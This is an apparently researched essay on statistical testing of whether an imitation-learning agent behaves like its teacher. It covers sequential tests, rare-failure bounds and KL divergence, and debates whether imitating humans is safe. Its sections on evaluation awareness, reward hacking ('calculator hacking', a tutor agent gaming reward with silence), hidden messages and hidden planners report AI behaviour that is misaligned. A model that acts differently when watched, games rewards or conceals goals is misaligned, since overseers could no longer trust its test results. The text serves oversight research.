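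How fast errors compound depends on the task. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that Foster and colleagues' result, in which the shortfall need not grow with the length of an episode, holds when the total cost of an episode is limited and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Errors can compound much faster in continuous control, such as steering or moving an arm. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Simchowitz and colleagues showed that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. If a steering error of one millimetre grew by 10% at every step, it would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. A low error rate on demonstrations therefore does not guarantee that a robot will succeed when its policy runs on its own, as the survey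 *Physical AI* (2026) also concludes.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Recorded histories can work well when someone other than the agent largely determines what happens next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those measured after the new model's release.

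Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

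Williams and colleagues separated two causes of such errors by also having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use. Most of the large errors came from differences between the software used in the test and in the product. Without those differences, the largest error from using an older model's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. Even public conversations from 2023 and 2024, with much older models, gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ones.

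These errors are small, probably because the new model wrote only one reply each time, users wrote half of every conversation, and successive models are similar. Agents that use tools are harder to test in this way. If the new model runs a command that the old one never ran, the log doesn't contain its output. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the missing outputs. When this simulator had only its basic instructions, a model that compared a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original conversation, the program code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

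### Choosing the next situation

A tester who can set up situations should choose the ones that produce evidence fastest. In the running example, suppose the operator turns left with probability 0.50 at every junction, while the imitator turns left with probability 0.55 at clear junctions and 0.66 when a trolley blocks the way. A turn at a clear junction then contributes 0.0050 nats of evidence on average, and a turn at a blocked one contributes 0.052, about ten times as much.

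The table shows the average time the one-sided test takes to detect the imitator at a false alarm rate of 5%. In ordinary use, trolleys block one junction in twenty.

| Share of junctions blocked | Nats per decision | Average decisions before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0050 | 610 |
| 5% (ordinary use) | 0.0074 | 415 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 110 |
| 100% | 0.052 | 60 |

With only two known policies, the tester should block every junction. The choice is harder when there are several possible imitators. Suppose a second one has the opposite pattern, with a probability of 0.66 at clear junctions and 0.55 at blocked ones. If the operator is steering and the tester blocks every junction, evidence against the second imitator builds up at only 0.005 nats per decision. Blocking half the junctions raises the slower of the two rates, one per imitator, to about 0.03.

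Herman Chernoff worked out a general method in 1959. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains that Wald's sequential test takes the source of observations as given, whereas Chernoff let the tester choose the next experiment. Statisticians now call this controlled sensing or active hypothesis testing. An overseer with a list of possible policies can use it as follows.

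1. Find the policy that makes the record so far most probable.
2. Assume for the moment that this policy is the true one. For every available situation, compute the KL divergence from it to each rival.
3. Choose the mixture of situations that gives the largest average divergence from the closest rival, and draw the next situation at random from that mixture.
4. Stop when the record is 1/c times as probable under the leading policy as under any other, where c is a small number fixed in advance. Otherwise return to the first step.

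As the permitted error rates approach zero, no other method needs appreciably fewer observations on average. The proof assumes that every situation helps at least slightly to distinguish every pair of hypotheses. This is a poor assumption for an imitator, which may match its teacher exactly in most situations. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes the assumption by occasionally choosing a situation uniformly at random. These random choices keep providing some evidence about every pair of policies, even while the tester's best guess is wrong.

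The tester may not be able to list every policy the imitator could have. According to *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (2019), Chernoff allowed for hypotheses that contain several distributions, and Albert extended the results to infinitely many, under some restrictions.

A tester can use earlier results to choose situations without raising the false alarm rate of a test based on the likelihood ratio. When the teacher is acting, the ratio's expected multiplier is at most 1 whatever situation comes next, so Ville's inequality still applies. A tester who has only samples must put both agents in the same situations, or a difference in the situations will look like a difference between the agents.

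Chernoff's method counts observations but ignores their cost. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) found that when a tester can choose which of several processes to check for faults, the method always selects all of them, whatever the cost. An overseer should compare evidence per unit of cost. A staged trolley gives about seven times as much evidence as an average decision in ordinary use, so staging one is worthwhile only if it costs less than about seven times as much as observing an ordinary decision.

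A robot also cannot jump straight from one situation to another. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013) covers a closer case, in which each observation may depend on the one before and different choices have different costs. An agent's choices may depend on its whole history, so a trolley may affect them differently in the first minute of a test than after eight hours of deliveries.

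### Differences that rarely show

Suppose the imitator matches the operator except that it keeps driving when a fire alarm sounds, while she always stops. An alarm affects one decision in 10,000. The chance of seeing no alarm in n decisions is 0.9999 to the power of n, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 decisions. At 400 decisions a day, the tester would have to watch for 75 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the difference at least once.

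The same calculation gives an upper limit when the tester has found no difference. If a visible difference occurs with probability p at each decision, the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 decisions with no difference, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and after 30,000 it could be one in 10,000. A fleet of robots that makes a million decisions a year might then ignore an alarm 100 times a year. (The earlier limit of 14% on the chance of losing a travel client in a run came from the exact version of this equation, with n = 20.)

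The 3/n rule assumes that the tester will recognise the difference the first time it appears. If the imitator ignores only half of the alarms, the visible difference occurs once in 20,000 decisions, and the tester needs about 60,000. If the operator takes some action during alarms with probability 0.50 and the imitator takes it with probability 0.55, the tester needs about 1,080 decisions made during alarms, which means almost 11 million decisions in all. The rule also assumes that occurrences are independent. An alarm that lasts ten minutes may affect dozens of decisions in a row, so the tester should count separate stretches of time instead of single decisions.

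Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour may take several examples. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They also allowed for up to ten new types, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough. These requirements raise the limit from 3/n to about 20/n, or 2.86 cases per 100,000. They had little evidence that ten occurrences would be enough, because the only new type they knew of, calculator hacking, was fairly common. Much rarer failures would probably not appear at all. One that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

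Staging the situation greatly reduces the number of observations needed. If the imitator always ignores fire alarms, one staged alarm is enough to reveal it. If it ignores half of them, five staged alarms give a 97% chance of catching it, while about the same chance in ordinary operation requires 60,000 decisions. If the imitator stops at all of 300 staged alarms, the probability that it ignores an alarm is at most about 1%. Since alarms affect one decision in 10,000, ignored alarms would then cause a visible difference in at most about one decision in a million. Establishing that limit by watching ordinary operation would take three million decisions.

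To get these savings, the tester has to know that alarms matter, how to stage one realistically, and how often alarms occur in use. If an imitator has a backdoor with a secret trigger, the tester does not know what to stage.

Williams and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which the tester samples suspicious situations more often than they occur and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a tester examines 500 decisions during alarms and 500 ordinary ones, and the imitator differs from the operator in 50 of the alarm decisions and none of the ordinary ones. The rate during alarms is 10%, so if one decision in 10,000 occurs during an alarm, alarms contribute about one difference per 100,000 decisions in use. But 500 ordinary decisions without a difference are still consistent with a rate of 0.6%, which is 600 times as large. The extra sampling makes the estimate for alarms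 precise but doesn't show how often the imitator differs in situations the tester had not thought of.

### Information that the imitator lacks

The teacher may react to something missing from the record. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. An engineer uses the films to train a policy that chooses a car's acceleration from the speeds and positions of that car and the one in front. The human drivers also watched the tail light of the car in front, which the drones cannot see.

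In a simplified version, every quantity has two values. The tail light is on half the time, whatever the cars' positions. For each combination of position and light, one action earns a score of 1 and the other earns 0, and the driver always picks the right one. In the drone's data, the driver seems to pick each action half the time in every position. An imitator that copies these frequencies perfectly chooses at random, so it averages 0.5 while the driver averages 1.

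No test on the drone's data can distinguish the imitator from the driver, however long the record, because positions and actions have exactly the same distribution for both. If the record includes the tail light, half of the imitator's actions are ones the driver would never take, so five decisions are enough to identify the imitator with 97% probability.

Recording the scores would also reveal the imitator, but the usual formula for the likelihood ratio would still miss the difference. It multiplies only the action probabilities, which are equal here, so the ratio stays at 1. Leaving out the environment is valid only if it responds in the same way to both agents. This condition fails when the light is not recorded, because the same position and action lead to a good result every time if the driver chose the action, and half of the time if the imitator did.

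Only some hidden influences cause this problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that a causal diagram alone guarantees that an imitator can match the teacher's results if and only if the imitator can see enough variables to meet one condition. Once those variables are fixed, the teacher's choice must be connected to the result only through the effect of the choice itself. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no bearing on whether an action was right, copying the frequencies would be enough. A tester should therefore first look for and record things that affect both the teacher's choices and their results.

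Hidden information can also make recorded histories misleading. Suppose the cars' positions stay the same and the tail light keeps its state from one step to the next 95% of the time. On the driver's records, an imitator that repeats the driver's last action is right 95% of the time, because that action shows the light's state one step earlier. When the imitator drives, the last action is its own and contains no information about the light, so it is right only half the time.

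### Tests that the agent can recognise

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Monitors that watch the agent in use might catch the change, but an overseer cannot count on them because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

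*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an audit by the AI company Anthropic of its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The company did not say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task.

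Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An overseer therefore cannot adjust test results on the assumption that they are always too favourable.

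For statistical inference, the signs of a test are part of the history. If the agent can recognise them, the record contains only histories with those signs, while histories in ordinary use lack them. The 3/n rule then limits how often the imitator differs from its teacher in tests, but not how often it differs in use, however large n is.

An overseer can use the same tools that tell an imitator from its teacher to measure how recognisable a test is. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The total variation distance between the two kinds of record is therefore at least about 0.93, so a rate measured in such a test could in principle differ from the rate in use by almost any amount. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations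 as tests, nearly the same as for real use, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

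## What an overseer may conclude from the result

A common reason to trust an imitator is that its teacher is safe and the imitator behaves like the teacher. A test that reliably tells the two apart undermines this reasoning, but it does not show that the imitator is dangerous.

### The argument from distinguishability

1. A test observes one agent for a fixed number of decisions. It errs at most 5% of the time, whichever agent is acting.
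2. The histories that the test flags form an event. This event has probability at least 0.95 under the imitator and at most 0.05 under the teacher.
3. The total variation distance between the two agents' histories is therefore at least 0.90.
4. Suppose a harmful event has probability q under the teacher. If the overseer knows only the total variation distance, all that follows is that the event's probability under the imitator is at most q plus that distance.
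5. This limit is at least q + 0.90. A guarantee that rests only on overall closeness to the teacher is therefore nearly empty over that many decisions.

In the running example, the best test reaches 5% errors after about 1,080 decisions. A robot that makes 400 decisions a day reaches that number in less than three days. If the teacher has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting somebody in that time, closeness alone guarantees only that the imitator's chance is at most about 90%.

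Each step is valid, but the conclusion is about the guarantee, not the imitator's behaviour. The event in step 2 may be harmless. If A means a left turn, for example, the event is a count of 568 or more left turns. A test might distinguish a language model from its teacher by a habit of phrasing, such as opening too many answers with the same word. A rejection refutes the claim that the two policies are the same, but the imitator may still be safe.

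The overseer should find out which differences distinguished the imitator from the teacher. If the flagged records contain more collisions than the teacher's, the rejection is direct evidence of danger. If the only difference is that they contain more left turns, the overseer still has to investigate collisions separately.

The argument also depends on the horizon. In the running example, the total variation distance over 20 decisions is only 0.18, so closeness gives a meaningful limit for one delivery, but the limit does not apply to a week of deliveries.

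An overseer can sometimes get a better guarantee by comparing less detailed records, such as only the collisions and late arrivals in each delivery. If the agent's records are close to the teacher's, this limits the probability of every event the records can describe, but not of events the overseer left out.

The chance that a flagged model really differs depends on how common real differences are among the models tested, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 services that host a published language model, 100 of which have altered it, using a test with false positive and false negative rates of 5%. The test flags about 95 of the altered services and 495 of the unaltered ones, so a flagged service has only about a 16% chance of being altered, not 95%. This problem matters less when an overseer tests an imitator trained on limited data, because such an imitator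 almost certainly differs from its teacher.

### Bounding the events that matter

A defender of the imitator can reply that the two policies don't need to match in every respect. The overseer should name the events that matter, such as a collision, and bound the probability of each. The KL divergence from imitator to teacher gives such a bound.

Let p be the probability of the named event under the imitator and q its probability under the teacher. Let KL be the total divergence over the horizon.

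1. Discard everything in the record except whether the event happened. This cannot increase the divergence, so what remains is at most the total:

   p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL.

2. Separate the terms that contain q from the rest. The left side becomes

   p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − [p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))].

3. The second term is never negative, so we can drop it. The expression in square brackets is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2.
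4. This leaves p ln(1/q) − ln 2 ≤ KL, and so

   p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

*Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) derives a nearly identical inequality with a slightly different constant.

Suppose the total divergence is 5 nats and the event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the teacher. The upper limit on its probability under the imitator is then (5 + 0.69)/20.7, or about 0.27. So an event that the teacher would almost never cause could happen more than a quarter of the time under the imitator.

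The table gives the limit for other totals, with q still at one in a billion. The limits in the last column come from solving the inequality in step 1 directly, which gives a lower limit when the divergence is small.

| Total KL (nats) | Decisions in the running example | Limit from the formula | Limit from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
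| 10 | 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Nobody who knows only the total divergence can improve much on these limits. Suppose the robot can open a drug cupboard at the start of each shift. The teacher opens it with probability one in a billion and the imitator with probability 0.27, and they are otherwise identical. This one decision contributes about 5 nats of divergence.

An overseer who knows where the divergence comes from can set a much lower limit. Suppose the overseer knows that the imitator picks A with probability 0.55 at every decision and is otherwise the same as the teacher. Over 1,000 decisions, the teacher picks A about 595 or more times in roughly one in a billion records, while the imitator does so in about 0.2% of them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other event that is as rare under the teacher is more probable under this imitator, so the limit is 0.2% instead of 27%.

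Probabilities as small as one in a billion matter because people seem to keep the worst outcomes very unlikely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. A teacher that never lets something happen may have an arbitrarily good reason. Total variation distance is about 0.01 for both increases. The KL divergence is about 0.004 nats for the rise from 1% to 2% and 0.15 nats for the rise from one in a billion to 1%, nearly 40 times as much.

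### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The bound requires the divergence from imitator to teacher. If that divergence is finite and the teacher never causes an event, the imitator never causes it either.

The divergence from teacher to imitator gives no such protection. When q is zero, the most it can establish is

p ≤ 1 − exp(−KL from teacher to imitator).

A divergence of one nat from teacher to imitator allows the imitator up to a 63% chance of doing something the teacher never does. The imitator that forgets the Michelin star on average once in a hundred dinners reaches this limit. Over a hundred dinners, the divergence is 1.005 nats, and the imitator has a 63% chance of forgetting the star at least once.

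Ordinary imitation training controls the divergence from teacher to imitator, the less protective direction, because it rewards the imitator for giving high probability to what the teacher did. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that an engineer who has only demonstrations can evaluate this divergence but not the reverse.

The direction matters again if engineers train the imitator further. Engineers train many language models first to predict human text and then to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may not keep the new agent's behaviour close to the humans' behaviour.

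Suppose the humans never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the humans to the imitator is 0.010 nats. If a new agent also takes the action 1% of the time, the divergence from the new agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the new agent to the humans is infinite. An overseer therefore cannot add the first two divergences to judge how close the new agent is to the humans, even if both are tiny.

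Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained an agent to play a tutor in text conversations, using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few replies used much of this allowance. After that, Mixtral gave a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of it. A separate language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

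The total divergence is a better guide for an overseer than the average per token. A divergence of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 nats per token, but all of it can come from one early change of behaviour that the agent keeps to for the rest of the conversation.

Ten nats correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in Mixtral's training data had a tutor who kept saying nothing. They infer that the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats from the humans, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is an estimate, since nobody could look up the humans' probabilities.

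A limit on total variation distance would work even less well. An agent that maximises reward under such a limit provably raises the probability only of the actions that earn the most reward, even if the imitator is perfect. If those actions are harmful, a permitted distance of 0.01 can add one percentage point to the chance of harm.

One proposed remedy is to measure the new agent's divergence from a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. As long as the true policy remains plausible, the cautious imitator never overstates the teacher's probabilities, so any limit on the new agent's divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the teacher. But the new agent may sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator for large models.

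### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test is evidence only against differences it could have detected. In the running example, the test flags an imitator that produces 568 or more As in 1,080 choices. It will miss an imitator that chooses A with probability 0.51 about 85% of the time, and it will almost never flag one that chooses A with probability 0.45, because it flags only an excess of As. An equivalence test avoids this weakness.

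Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose engineers train 20 imitators, all at 0.55, test each one on a fresh record and submit any that passes. The chance that at least one passes is about 66%. The overseer should ask how many imitators the engineers tested and run a new test on the one they submitted.

A pass also covers only the situations in the record, and even there, by the 3/n rule, it leaves room for rare differences.

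The distinguisher, the person or program that looks for differences, has limits too. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a human who answers requests with photos of cat drawings, and an imitator that produces similar photos but hides messages in them. If the distinguisher cannot detect the messages, it cannot tell the imitator from the human, even though the difference could be important. Sudoku is a much easier case, because a distinguisher that knows the human always solves the puzzle can check each answer and catch an imitator that fails.

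Engineers can avoid relying on a distinguisher by scoring the imitator on the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. An imitator gains nothing from hidden messages under this rule. But *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes that this score makes it hard to tell whether the imitator is good in absolute terms. An imitator that cannot solve Sudoku gives the correct solution a low probability, but even a good imitator of a person whose answers vary widely gives a low probability to any one of them.

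If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, two policies can produce very different distributions of histories that no efficient external test can distinguish.

### Is indistinguishability from humans a safe target?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one, so training an imitator to be indistinguishable from humans gives it a safe target.

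This reasoning works for a perfect copy, provided that the humans it copies would not cause the catastrophe themselves. It is weaker for an approximate copy. Suppose an imitator matches people exactly except that it tries to seize control in one episode out of 10,000. Anybody would recognise such an attempt, but a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 90% chance of containing no attempts.

When Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett objected that no human has ever had the ability to take total control. Records of human behaviour therefore contain no data on what people would do if they had it. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that they are unlikely to become extremely powerful, and he thought this was a poor long-term guarantee of safety.

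Grilo replied that few people seek that much power, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that many people do want wealth and power but don't gain total control because they lack the ability.

Barnett's objection is hard to answer with a test. An overseer can stage a fire alarm for both the operator and the robot, but nobody can give a human teacher control of the world to see what happens, so the equivalence claim for that situation rests on extrapolation. How much this matters depends on whether an imitator could ever reach such a position. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to believe that pure imitation learning would generalise beyond the capability of the people it copies, which supports Barnett's view that imitators are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited.

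Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, objected that some people want human extinction. An excellent copy of such a person would be dangerous, so the argument holds only if the overseer has reason to trust the teacher.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries about how the imitator produces its behaviour. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible imitator may also learn to plan, though probably not exactly as the person does. For example, a person may plan over a limited period, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. It might then pursue power or resources as a means to its goals, which the person would not have done.

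A test could easily miss a difference in how far ahead the operator and the imitator plan. An operator who plans for her own shift and an imitator that plans for the whole year might choose the same routes on every ordinary day. Their choices would differ only when an action had drawbacks today but was useful months later, so the record would have to include such choices. A network might also learn to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, and a test of the finished imitator would come too late to catch a problem during training.

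Krueger was uncertain how serious the problem was and listed reasons why it might not be serious. Mistakes in copying a human might be fairly harmless, and engineers might be able to rule out models that plan. The human might also know things that the imitator does not, in which case the imitator might produce the same decisions in a very different way.

Cohen and Hutter reply to a version of this argument in which optimal planning is a simpler explanation of human behaviour than human planning is. They point out that a predictor has to explain all of its training data, so a model that acts like a human in most contexts and plans optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. They also argue that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure success, so the data would count heavily against the optimal planner. This is a strong reply to the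 idea that training would favour a planner with no human limits, but a weaker one if the planner's horizon is only somewhat too long, because much less of the data would contradict that planner.

A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that the safety claim specify the situations in which the imitator is indistinguishable from the human, the class of distinguishers, and the information they have. A distinguisher would not need to be very clever to recognize that a human would not take over a laboratory by force. To catch a subtler plan, it might need access to the imitator's internal computation as well as its actions. Krueger doubted that engineers could build such an ideal distinguisher in time for it to be useful. Stating the claim this way still makes it easier to evaluate, because the overseer must say which differences the distinguisher could have missed.

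*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* takes another approach, based on the imitator that asks for help. A planner hidden inside the imitator can affect the world only through the imitator's actions, so a limit on the probability of an event also limits the planner's ability to cause it, whatever the planner wants. However, the limit that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved is very loose for histories of realistic length.

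Another worry is that a hidden planner might imitate well during training so that nobody changes it, then pursue its own goal in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts humans. A component that approves everything would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They do not consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. Passing a test cannot rule out such a planner either, because a planner that hid its goal during training might also hide it during testing.

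### When the imitator cannot match its teacher

All of these arguments assume that the imitator can copy its teacher well. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers an imitator that cannot. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

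A robot that always stacks the blocks slowly does something the person never does, so a single trial identifies it. Its divergence from the person is infinite, and its total variation distance is 1. A robot that always knocks the pile over does something the person does in 5% of trials, so its divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and its total variation distance is 0.95. An overseer who ranked the robots by closeness to the person would therefore choose the second robot, even though it never completes the task and the first always does.

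Christiano concludes that engineers may have to give up some imitation and train the robot to achieve results. An overseer can solve much of the problem by naming the events that matter. For example, if the claim is that the pile falls in at most 5% of trials, the slow robot passes and the clumsy one fails. The problem remains when the overseer cannot list every important event and was relying on the robot's closeness to the teacher to cover the rest.

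In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human teacher adapt as well. An evaluator tries to tell the human's attempts from the machine's, and the machine tries to pass for the human. The human always completes the task but otherwise tries to pass for the machine. In the block example, the human can slow down to ten seconds. The robot can then copy a successful attempt, leaving no difference for the evaluator to detect.

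Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a video game example. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. The evaluator learns that any player who collects a star is human, so the machine keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the human's score in another way. If the human stops collecting stars, the evaluator has to find some other difference, and the machine can learn to play well.

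The method works only if the human and the machine can do the task the same way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the evaluator can always tell them apart. The human also has to understand what the evaluator is detecting, which may take many attempts or an evaluator that can explain its judgments.

With this method, a test that finds a match shows that the robot behaves like the adapted human, who stacks blocks slowly on purpose. The overseer still has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable, and should do so by watching the adapted human, because the safety record of the original, faster human may not apply.

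### A model test report

Suppose the teacher in the running example is an older steering program that turns left with probability 0.50 at every junction of one hospital floor. Engineers want to replace it with an imitator. The overseer cares about collisions but also wants to know whether the imitator steers the same way, because the hospital's safety case relies on the old program's record. Before the test, the overseer writes down two claims and how to test each.

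| | Steering | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The imitator turns left with probability 0.50 | The imitator hits somebody in at most one delivery in 1,000 |
| Setting | This floor, weekday traffic | This floor, weekday traffic |
| Test | Observe 1,080 decisions; reject the claim at 568 or more left turns | Observe 3,000 deliveries; accept the claim only if there are no collisions |
| Chance of wrongly rejecting the claim | 4.7% | 26% if the true rate is one in 10,000 |
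| Chance of wrongly passing the imitator | 5.3% if it turns left with probability 0.55 | At most 5% if its rate is above the limit |
| Result | 594 left turns: claim rejected | No collisions: claim accepted |

The record of 594 left turns is about 220 times as probable under an imitator that turns left with probability 0.55 as under the teacher. The 95% confidence interval for the imitator's probability of turning left is 0.52 to 0.58.

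The collision test takes far longer than the steering test. It requires 3,000 deliveries, or 60,000 decisions at 20 per delivery, which would take one robot 150 days. The 54 deliveries in the steering test could at best have shown that the collision rate was below about 5%. The overseer cannot shorten the collision test by relying on the teacher's good record, because the steering test showed that the imitator does not share the teacher's policy.

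The overseer is entitled to write:

On this floor, in weekday traffic, the imitator steers differently from the teacher, turning left in 594 of 1,080 decisions. It hit nobody in 3,000 deliveries, so an overseer may conclude with 95% confidence that its collision rate in these conditions is at most one per 1,000 deliveries.

The result supports using the imitator on this floor if one collision in 1,000 deliveries is acceptable. It does not show that the imitator is as safe as the teacher, because the overseer did not compare their collision rates. It also does not cover weekends, fire alarms or other floors.

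If the imitator had turned left only 550 times, the steering test would not have flagged it. The overseer could then have written that a test with about a 95% chance of detecting an imitator at 0.55 had found no difference, but could not have written that the imitator and the teacher were the same.
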